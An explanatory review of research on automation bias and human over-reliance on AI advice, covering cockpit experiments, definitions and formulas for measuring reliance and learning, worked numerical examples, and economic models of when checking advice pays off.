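# Automation Bias and Over-Reliance on AI Advice: How Often People Copy an Expert System and What It Does to Their Errors

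## What automation bias is and when following advice becomes a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1990s, in aircraft cockpits, and researchers now look for it wherever people take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), for example in medicine and the military. Machine advice is often better than a person's own judgement, so following it can prevent errors as well as cause them. Which happens more often depends on how good the advice is and whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

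A laboratory task shows the choice in a simple form. In *Let people fail!* (2024), people with no expertise in the subject ran a simulated nuclear power plant. Every action changed the state of the plant, and some conditions damage it beyond repair, as *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023) explains in an earlier description of the task. At each step participants could press a button to ask an AI what it would do, and another to ask why. The AI was an expert agent, meaning an adviser that performs the task better than the person it advises. Suppose a participant has settled on one action and the agent names a different one. The participant has to choose, without yet knowing who is right. There are four possible outcomes:

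| | The participant follows the advice | The participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and ending up wrong. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

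Researchers define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when wrong advice leads a person to change a correct first decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe a looser convention, more common in earlier studies, that counts any acceptance of wrong advice, even by someone who already had the wrong answer. The stricter definition better captures the harm that advice does, since a person who was already wrong loses little by agreeing. However, it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and such records are rare outside the laboratory.

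Many studies also report a switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person drops their first answer for the adviser's. Whether a high switch rate is good depends on how often the adviser is right, so the rate means little on its own. The same group of people can both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. For example, the question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice and gave up 1.7% of their initially correct answers for wrong advice.

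### Cockpit research in the 1990s

Much of the early evidence came from flight simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist advised pilots facing a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a similar result from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine because of a single false warning, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not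 enough to diagnose a fire.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make commission errors when they act on wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. When the pilots in their study described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared.

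People miss things without computers too, so it was unclear whether automation caused omission errors. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, describes the design. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

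Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, even though the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Only the rate of missed events has a comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

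Aviation Today's account leaves out that students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid made people much worse on the 12 events where it failed, but their gains on the other 88 outweighed those losses. Based on Skitka's averages, the aid led to about half a correct response fewer on each event where it failed and about an eighth of one more on each of the rest, so it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on around one event in five. This assumes that people would have behaved the same way with a worse aid, which is doubtful, as they might have noticed and checked more.

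Later research extended the idea from cockpit warnings to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Trust, complacency, offloading and aversion

People can rely too much on a machine without overestimating it. The students in the 1999 experiment estimated on average that about 82% of their aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they obeyed the wrong ones most of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something a person does. People may even rely on a system they distrust. Jovchevski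 and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could reliably predict behaviour but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Counting how often people follow advice therefore measures reliance better than a questionnaire about trust does.

Complacency is closer to automation bias, and the two overlap. Complacent people monitor a machine less closely, so they detect fewer malfunctions than when they run the process by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency explains omission errors well but commission errors less completely, since people make some of those after looking at the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues also point to a review by Lyell and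 Coiera that found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as reading computer-interpreted electrocardiograms.

Cognitive offloading means deliberately handing a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and it need not involve any error of judgement. Over-reliance, by contrast, is typically unintended, as Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise. The person means to make the decision but ends up adopting the machine's.

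The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject machine advice even when the machine outperforms them, often after seeing it make a mistake. The likely result is under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, warns that aversion can be just as harmful in practice. It also cites an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore be less likely to catch the few errors a very good adviser makes.

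### What is wrong with following a machine that is usually right?

When a machine is nearly always right, following it seems sensible, and it is harder to say what counts as a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the AI's answer has surely chosen well, but if the answer turns out to be wrong, the four-outcome table would class the choice as over-reliance. The paper calls this outcome-graded reliance and proposes a strategy-graded alternative, under which reliance is appropriate if the person has good reason to expect the AI to do better. These reasons can go beyond a track record. For example, experienced photographers leave automatic exposure on for most pictures but override it for snowy landscapes, where they know it can err.

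The strategy-graded definition is fairer for a single decision. In an experiment, where researchers know the right answers and can count hundreds of decisions, outcomes are still informative because good and bad luck tend to even out. But meeting either definition doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In another example from the same paper, an AI is right only 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise work alone. One reaches 82% accuracy and the other 55%, mainly because their accuracy without the AI was 80% and 50%.

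Jovchevski and colleagues treat the question as an ethical one. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it far outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check. They are concerned with operators who have evidence available against the machine's output. In what they call weak automation bias, the operator never consults that evidence, and they treat this failure as a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, the operator has looked at the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

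It is debatable whether the strong form exists. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. A reviewer of their article objected that the experts may have lacked confidence in their own judgment, in which case deferring could have been rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers but still accepts its assessment of an applicant with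 an irregular income.

The loan officer is a persuasive case of automation bias because there was a specific reason to doubt the advice before anyone knew the outcome. The pathology figures are less persuasive because the same habit of deferring may have produced both the 29 improvements and the 38 errors. Labelling only the errors as bias repeats the problem of judging decisions by their outcomes. Overall, though, these experts gained nothing from changing their minds.

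Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias is wrong for reasons beyond the errors it causes. A radiologist who believes a lung nodule is suspicious, but discharges the patient because the system labelled it benign, acts against their own belief and so, on one view of autonomy, does not act autonomously. They concede that this does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more, but argue that someone who keeps deferring as the system's errors accumulate may no longer be revising their beliefs properly. Their second argument is about duty. When lives or basic interests are at stake, a human is kept in charge so that somebody weighs the reasons in the particular case, and the system's general reliability is not enough to replace that judgement. This seems the stronger argument, since it holds however confident the operator is. But if the machine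 really is much better, more human judgement could mean more errors for the people affected.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*), the only psychological bias the Act names (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems in listed areas such as education and asylum (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

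### Errors with help and errors without it

The errors discussed so far are ones people make while they have the advice. Their unassisted performance, meaning how well they do the task without the AI, has to be measured separately. A novice who copied every action of the expert agent in the power-plant task would run the plant about as well as the agent, but nobody could tell from that record what the novice had learned. Some studies therefore have two phases. In the training phase, people practise with or without the AI. In the assessment phase, they perform the task without it. The 1999 flight experiment had no assessment phase. It compared students who had the aid with students who never did, so its results don't show how the aided students would have performed if the researchers had then switched the aid off.

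Help can improve performance now and weaken it later. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises this possibility, citing research on cognitive offloading that suggests external aids improve immediate results while changing how people remember, reason and spend mental effort. Deskilling means losing a skill by relying on a tool that does the work instead. Beginners who rely on the tool may never acquire the skill.

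A doctor could follow only correct recommendations, and so make no over-reliance errors, but still lose diagnostic skill for lack of practice. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from dependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own thinking. They note that each can occur without the other. They consider some losses tolerable, such as slower mental arithmetic, because calculators are so dependable. They are more worried about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, because these are not yet reliably correct and because the abilities at risk include the critical thinking people need to evaluate advice.

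## How following, over-reliance and learning are measured

A person's final decision shows whether they agreed with an adviser, but not whether the advice influenced them. In most laboratory studies, people therefore answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge. They used it to study advice between people before anyone applied it to AI.

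*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the usual steps. Participants read a profile of someone, chose between two predictions about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. The confidence ratings can show that the AI influenced a person who kept the same answer but became much less sure of it.

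Researchers can't distinguish copying from agreement unless they know what a person would have answered before seeing the advice. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have reached the diagnosis alone or copied it from the AI. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) criticise the common practice of counting how often final answers match the advice, because the count mixes these two cases. They add that it matters ethically whether AI advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

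Counting every error made after wrong advice as over-reliance can greatly overstate the AI's effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Participants did not record their own judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the tutors made the wrong judgement 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. Each participant also judged some responses without seeing a verdict, and on those the AI would have got wrong, the two groups erred 52% and 54% of the time. The wrong verdicts therefore added about 14 and 22 percentage points, and most of the errors would probably have happened anyway. These estimates are rough because each person saw only four wrong verdicts in each version of the interface.

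A condition without AI can therefore substitute for participants' first answers, but only at the group level. It shows the net number of errors the advice added, but not which decisions the advice changed.

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may give the advice less weight than people who have not committed to one. Most software outside the laboratory shows its advice straight away, so switch rates measured by asking for a first answer could understate how much people copy in ordinary use.

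### Three types of move

The same idea works for tasks that consist of many actions in a row. In the power-plant experiment, *Let people fail!* sorted participants' moves into three types:

- **Equal:** the person had already chosen the action that the agent suggested.
- **Follow self:** the two choices differed, and the person kept their own.
- **Follow AI:** the two choices differed, and the person changed to the agent's.

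Only the last two types can show influence, because on an equal move there is nothing to give up. None of the types shows whether the move was good.

The power plant had twelve possible actions, so a participant could respond to a suggestion with a third action that fits none of the types. Participants also had to ask for each suggestion. If they asked mainly when they were unsure, the share of follow-AI moves would be higher than if the agent had commented on every step.

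### The formulas

The three counts are enough for the two simplest rates, provided that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares:

- agreement rate = (equal + follow AI) ÷ all decisions
- switch rate = follow AI ÷ (follow AI + follow self)

The agreement rate is the weaker measure of influence. Two experts who never speak to each other will agree most of the time because both are usually right.

When the answer is a number, such as the distance between two cities, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

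- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400 km, hears 600 km and settles on 500 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. People gave more weight to advisers who seemed better, but on average they moved less than halfway even towards those who seemed best.

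None of these formulas takes account of who was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that do, both restricted to cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects by following right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

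Perfect discrimination between right and wrong advice gives 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach this, partly because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. In a yes-or-no task, the strict over-reliance rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance, so a person who keeps 70% of their right answers against wrong advice has an over-reliance rate of 30%.

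### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each decide the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 80 and the person, without advice, on 60. Their errors are independent, so the person is right on 60% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. They disagree on 44 cases, and the AI is right on 32 of these and wrong on 12. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer on 28 of the 32 and 9 of the 12.

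| First answer and advice | Cases | Switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | – | 48 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 8 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **37** | **79** |

In 56 of 100 decisions, the person's first answer matched the AI's advice. In the other 44, the person switched to the AI's answer 37 times and kept their own 7 times. The agreement rate, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 93%. The switch rate, which is the share of disagreements where the person switched, is 37 of 44, or 84%. The AI was right in 32 of the disagreements and the person switched in 28 of those, so relative AI reliance is 87.5%. The person was right in the other 12 and kept their answer in 3, so relative self-reliance is 25%.

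The over-reliance rate depends on how it is defined. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 cases and the person ends up wrong on 17 of them, a rate of 85%. On eight of those 17, the person already had the wrong answer before seeing any advice. The person was right at first on the other 12 of the 20 cases and gave up the right answer on nine of them, so counting only those changes gives a rate of 75%. The gap between the two rates would be wider for a less capable person, who would share more of the AI's errors by chance.

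The final score is 79, well above the 60 the person would have scored alone. Copying every AI answer would have given 80. Perfect discrimination, which means switching whenever the AI is right and never when it is wrong, would have given 92. No higher score was possible, because neither the person nor the AI had the right answer in the other eight cases.

This person got 19 more cases right with the advice than without it, but still did slightly worse than someone who copied every answer. Switching on a random 84% of the disagreements would have given about 77 correct answers, so their judgement about when to switch added around two. They kept three right answers when the AI was wrong, but rejected four corrections when it was right. A person improves on an AI's accuracy only if they keep more right answers than they reject corrections. Schemmer and colleagues likewise count reliance as appropriate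 only if, across a set of decisions, the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

Neither rate alone shows whether people can tell right advice from wrong. A person who ignores all advice has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and a person who copies everything has a relative AI reliance of 100%. The ability to discriminate shows in the gap between how often people switch towards right advice and how often they switch towards wrong advice, which are 87.5% and 75% in the example.

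A single rate is easy to misread, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The group that received advice without explanations switched towards right advice only 30% of the time and towards wrong advice about 28% of the time, so they were reluctant to switch in general and barely distinguished good advice from bad. This fits their accuracy, which was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Schemmer and colleagues report the 28% as a relative self-reliance of about 72%, and conclude from it that these people could largely tell when the advice was wrong.

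### Switching too often and switching on the wrong cases

The person in the example scored 79 points, which was worse than the AI and suggests they should have followed it more. But of the 13 cases they lost compared with perfect discrimination, nine came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same conflict in published experiments.

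Guo and colleagues separate how often a person switches from which cases they switch on. They first work out how often an ideally rational person with the same information would switch. They then calculate the best score anyone could reach at the real person's switch rate. The difference between the ideal person's score and this best score is the loss from switching too often or too seldom. The difference between this best score and the real person's score is what they call discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases.

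Suppose first that an ideal person could use the information in the example to tell whether they or the AI was right in every case. The ideal switch rate would then be 32 of 44, or 73%, so the real person's 84% is too high. With the same 37 switches, the person could at best accept all 32 pieces of right advice and five pieces of wrong advice, for a score of 87. Five of the 13 lost cases are therefore due to switching too often, and the other eight to switching on the wrong cases. Advising this person to trust the AI less would address the smaller part of the problem.

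If nothing in the cases could help anyone tell right advice from wrong, an ideal person would switch every time, because the AI is right in 73% of the disagreements, and would score 80. The same 84% would then be too low. Researchers can look at identical behaviour and disagree about whether people rely too much or too little, because the answer depends on what those people could have known. That is harder to establish than how they behaved.

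Guo and colleagues also measure losses in points, or whatever reward the task uses, instead of in distance from the ideal switch rate. If a person and an AI are both guessing, every switch rate gives equally poor results, so calling one excessive would be meaningless. They reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretation had not accounted for. However, the method is harder to use than the simpler rates, because researchers need people's first answers and a model of what a rational person could infer from each case.

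### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 results, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Even these studies used different measures: 13 reported an over-reliance rate, 10 reported relative AI reliance, nine reported relative self-reliance and eight reported an under-reliance rate. Final accuracy was the most common measure, in 16 studies, although it combines the effects of good and bad advice in one number. Eight studies reported agreement and eight reported switching. Ibrahim and colleagues describe other researchers who add the two halves of appropriate reliance together, take the ratio between them, or only check whether people do better with the AI than without it.

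The measures differ because they define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten studies compared only the final answer with the advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third approach that asks whether the technology's dominance over the user helped or harmed the decision. Someone who is wrong at first and stays wrong after wrong advice counts as over-reliant under the first approach, is excluded under the second, and shows "detrimental reliance" under the third.

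Raees and Papangelis's appendix defines over-reliance in another way, dividing the right answers that people gave up by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. In the worked example that is 9 of 44, or 20%. Three papers could therefore report over-reliance of 85%, 75% and 20% for the same person without any arithmetic errors, so anyone comparing rates across papers has to check what each one divides by. The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, with the final estimate in the denominator, so a person who barely moved from their first estimate would get a very high score.

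Twenty of the 22 studies collected participants' first answers in at least one experiment, so researchers could recalculate many of the studies' results in a common form. Other limitations are harder to fix. Twenty studies relied on lay participants, mostly online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Most looked at one-off decisions with a fixed right answer. The formulas are hard to apply to a chatbot that drafts a report, because the user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and never have had a first answer. The review also found that studies rarely measured deskilling.

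*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance that compares a user's workflow with counterfactual ones, and tests it against how well users could answer questions about the system. Users who relied more on the tool tended to recall less, but the correlation was only −0.145, compared with −0.101 for the best existing measure, and accounts for about 2% of the differences in recall between users. Some users had both high reliance and high recall, apparently because they were using the tool to learn. Learning therefore needs to be tested separately, because even an improved measure of reliance is a poor guide to what a particular person has learned.

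### Measuring learning

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes assisted output from the change in unassisted capability, both of which can be called "performance". Assisted output is the essay, program or answer that a person produces with the AI. The change in unassisted capability, ΔK = K₁ − K₀, is the person's ability without the tool after a period of use minus their ability without it beforehand.

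To measure this change, researchers add a baseline test without AI before the training and assessment phases. They also randomly assign people to practise with or without the AI.

Suppose two groups both score 40 at baseline. The first practises with an AI and scores 85 during training, then 60 in the assessment. The second practises alone and scores 55 during training, then 70 in the assessment. The AI raised scores during training by 30 points but reduced the gain from baseline to assessment from 30 points to 20.

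Each part of the design prevents a different mistake. Someone who saw only the training phase would conclude that the AI group was far more skilled. Given only the AI group's rise from 40 to 60, they might credit the AI with 20 points of learning, when practice alone would have produced more. Without the baseline, the lower assessment score might look like deskilling, even though the AI group ended up better than it began. To show deskilling, a study needs people who already had the skill and whose unassisted performance then fell, ideally while similar people without the AI kept their skill.

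A test straight after training can also mislead. People may remember an answer for ten minutes and forget it within a week, or they may have memorised a sequence of actions that works only for the problems they practised. Fan therefore asks for two further tests without the AI, a retention test after a delay and a transfer test on new problems that depend on the same principles. In the power-plant study, for example, participants trained for 30 minutes, completed a ten-minute assessment phase, and then answered questions on the rules of the plant and on how to generalise from them.

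These tests of unassisted capability matter because performance during practice can be a poor guide to learning. Fan draws on research into "desirable difficulties", which finds that effortful practice, such as recalling facts from memory and correcting one's own mistakes, often leads to more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. An AI that removes the effort could therefore reduce learning, but this research does not show whether it does.

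Fan also distinguishes the help researchers assign from the share of the thinking people do themselves. One participant may click through an AI's hints until the answer appears, while another who receives complete answers may check every step. Random assignment shows the average effect of a given kind of help, but it can't prove that people learned less because they thought less, since each person chose how to use the help. People who ask for explanations may be more motivated, and might have learned more with any tool.

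Everyday records rarely meet these requirements. Fan reanalysed data on 181 university students and found they scored substantially higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. This gap is not a reliable measure of dependence on AI, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, and students had often done better on coursework than in exams before chatbots existed. Records from AI companies cover millions of conversations but contain no tests of unassisted ability. Controlled studies include such tests, but typically have between a few dozen and about a thousand participants. Fan estimates that a study of ordinary student use would need thousands, because the effects are likely to be smaller and noisier outside an experiment.

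### Why raw error counts mislead

In a task with many moves, a group can make more errors than another but have a lower error rate. If one group makes 20 errors in 200 moves and another makes 15 in 100, the first group's error rate is 10% and the second's is 15%. When everyone has the same amount of time, groups often make different numbers of moves, because asking an AI for advice and waiting for the reply takes time. In the power-plant study, people without an agent made more moves in training and also damaged the plant more often, yet they did better than most of the assisted groups on the final test. The researchers compared the three move types as percentages because the number of moves varied so much.

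Error percentages are only partly comparable between groups when each move changes the situation for the next. A single mistake can lead to several difficult decisions in a row, which someone who copies an expert agent may never face. Two groups can therefore have different error rates partly because they faced different situations. The fairest comparison gives everyone the same starting positions in the assessment phase.

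Errors also mean different things in the two phases. During training, a participant may pull a lever just to see what happens. That counts as an error if it damages the plant, but it may teach the participant something that following the agent would not. Participants have less reason to experiment in the assessment phase, so an error there is better evidence of what they cannot do. A low error count in training may reflect skill, the agent's help or a lack of exploration, and researchers need the assessment results to begin to distinguish between these.

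## What theory predicts: when copying an expert lowers errors and when it raises them

For a single decision, the best rule is to follow an adviser when it is more likely than you to be right about that case. Copying then lowers errors over many decisions, even if you sometimes accept a wrong answer. The rule needs adjusting when checking takes effort, when one decision affects later ones, when people will later have to decide without the adviser, and when many people copy the same source.

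### Following advice on a single decision

Whether copying an adviser lowers errors depends on the type of case as well as the adviser's overall accuracy, because an adviser may be much more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose a doctor and an AI both read 100 scans. On the 80 routine scans, the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 70%. On the 20 unusual ones, the AI is right 50% of the time and the doctor 75%. The AI gets 86 scans right overall and the doctor 71, so a doctor who copies every answer makes 14 errors instead of 29. But a doctor who copies the AI on the routine scans and uses their own judgment on the unusual ones makes only 9.

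To get this extra benefit, the doctor has to recognise the unusual scans. On average, overruling the AI prevents a quarter of an error on each unusual scan and adds a quarter of an error on each routine scan that the doctor mistakes for an unusual one. Overruling therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the scans that look unusual really are. A doctor who can't sort them that well will make the fewest errors by copying the AI on every scan, even though it is no better than chance on a fifth of them.

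Effort also changes the rule. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work one out at a cost. The person does best to accept if:

- AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and working it out takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 points, the threshold drops by ten percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept advice that is right only 72% of the time. Their error rate rises from 20% to 28%, but the effort they save slightly outweighs the extra errors. Holstein and colleagues conclude that over-reliance can arise among perfectly rational people who know exactly how good the AI is. Their rule counts only the rewards and penalties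 the person feels, so following it can be rational for that person and still bad for a patient or client.

People can also combine the AI's evidence with their own instead of choosing between two answers. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show that an ideal reasoner who does this is at least as accurate as either the person or the AI alone. But if a doctor and an AI have both noticed the same shadow on a scan, a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice. A more capable AI can then make the doctor less accurate. For someone who fully trusts the AI, this can happen when they already have more than half of the AI's evidence.

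But the loss from double-counting looks small. Under the model's formula, a fully trusting person who is right 76% of the time when working alone would fall to about 75% at worst. Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from older chatbots. These people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would, but their accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points.

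### When a check is worth its cost

When people can't tell at a glance whether advice is wrong, they can sometimes find out by checking it. Checking is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than the loss it prevents on average. That average is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the loss the error would cause. For example, if advice is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 60% of errors and each error causes a loss of 10 units, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 10, or 0.3 units. People should make a check if the time and effort it takes are worth 0.2 units, but skip it if they are worth 0.4.

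The better the adviser, the less a check is worth. The following illustration covers 1,000 decisions, with a check that costs 0.2 units and the same catch rate and loss as before:

| Advice that is wrong | Value of a check | Does checking pay? | Wrong answers | Errors left after any checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | Yes | 50 | 20 |
| 4% | 0.24 | Yes | 40 | 16 |
| 3% | 0.18 | No | 30 | 30 |
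| 1% | 0.06 | No | 10 | 10 |

When the adviser's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, people stop checking the advice. All of the adviser's remaining errors then get through, compared with 40% before, but total errors still halve, from 2% to 1% of cases. A researcher who measured only how often people accept wrong advice would see a sharp rise in over-reliance, even though people were making fewer mistakes.

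But total errors nearly double when the adviser's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, because the people who were catching most of its mistakes stop checking. Stopping is reasonable for people who bear both the errors and the effort of checking, since their combined loss falls from 360 units to 300, all of it now from errors.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find a similar drop in a model where people decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI will fail. In a simple case, doing the whole task takes effort worth a tenth of the task's value. The person does all of it if the AI is at most 90% reliable, and none of it if the AI is more reliable. Raising reliability from 90% to 91% therefore lowers average output from 100% of its maximum to 91%.

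These sudden drops occur because effort is all or nothing. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), people instead choose how much to check, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the checking removes. In this model, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but it can when there are three, even if the advice is always correct.

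In their example, a treatment harms 60% of patients (a payoff of −3), mildly helps 30% (+1) and greatly helps the 10% who are severely ill (+3). Without AI, the doctor runs tests and achieves an average payoff of 0.364 per patient. An AI then identifies every severely ill patient. The doctor treats those patients, but treatment is twice as likely to harm the rest as to help them, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average payoff falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The doctor is still better off, because the tests had cost 0.244 per patient. Nobody followed wrong advice, so no measure of over-reliance would detect the drop in payoff.

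All of these models assume that people know how good the adviser is. If advice is wrong 5% of the time but people believe the figure is 1%, they will value the check in the first example at 0.06 instead of 0.3 and skip it when it would have been worthwhile. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study people who divide limited effort among several projects. If people judge the AI correctly, a better AI improves their joint results. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the results worse. If they underrate it, the results still improve, but more slowly.

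People also have less reason to check the AI's advice when someone else bears the loss from an error. If an error means a loss of 10 units for the patient but only one for the doctor, the same check is worth 0.03 to the doctor. Employers could reward vigilance, but Qi and Wang cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that this can become harder as the AI becomes more reliable. Another option is to make checking easier, which researchers have tested in experiments with mazes.

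### Why an expert's best move can be wrong for a novice

In a sequence of moves, the value of a recommendation depends on what the person does next. A chess engine evaluates a move by what would happen if both sides played superbly from then on, so a novice who copies one move and then continues alone may reach a position that only an engine could win.

The Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, makes this precise. In its simplest form:

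- value of a move = immediate reward + expected value of the position it leads to

The value of the position after a move depends on who will play the rest of the game. An engine assumes the best possible play, so it recommends the move that is best for a perfect player. For someone who will continue alone, the position's value is the average result that person would get by playing the remaining moves. This difference is decisive in chess because the reward comes only at the end of the game.

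Suppose a chess player can choose between a sharp attack and a quiet move. The attack wins if the player finds five precise moves and loses otherwise. The engine would find all five and win every time, but a player with an 80% chance of finding each one would win only 33% of the time (0.8^5). After the quiet move, the engine would win 80% of games and the player 60%. The engine therefore recommends the attack, although the quiet move would nearly double the player's chances of winning. If the player could copy the engine for the rest of the game, the attack would be the better choice.

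Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, used this idea to design advice. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online chess games to predict which move a player of a given rating would make and how the game would end. A value-aware intervention is the move with the best predicted result for a player of that rating. They compared these moves with the choices of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and with the moves people had originally played.

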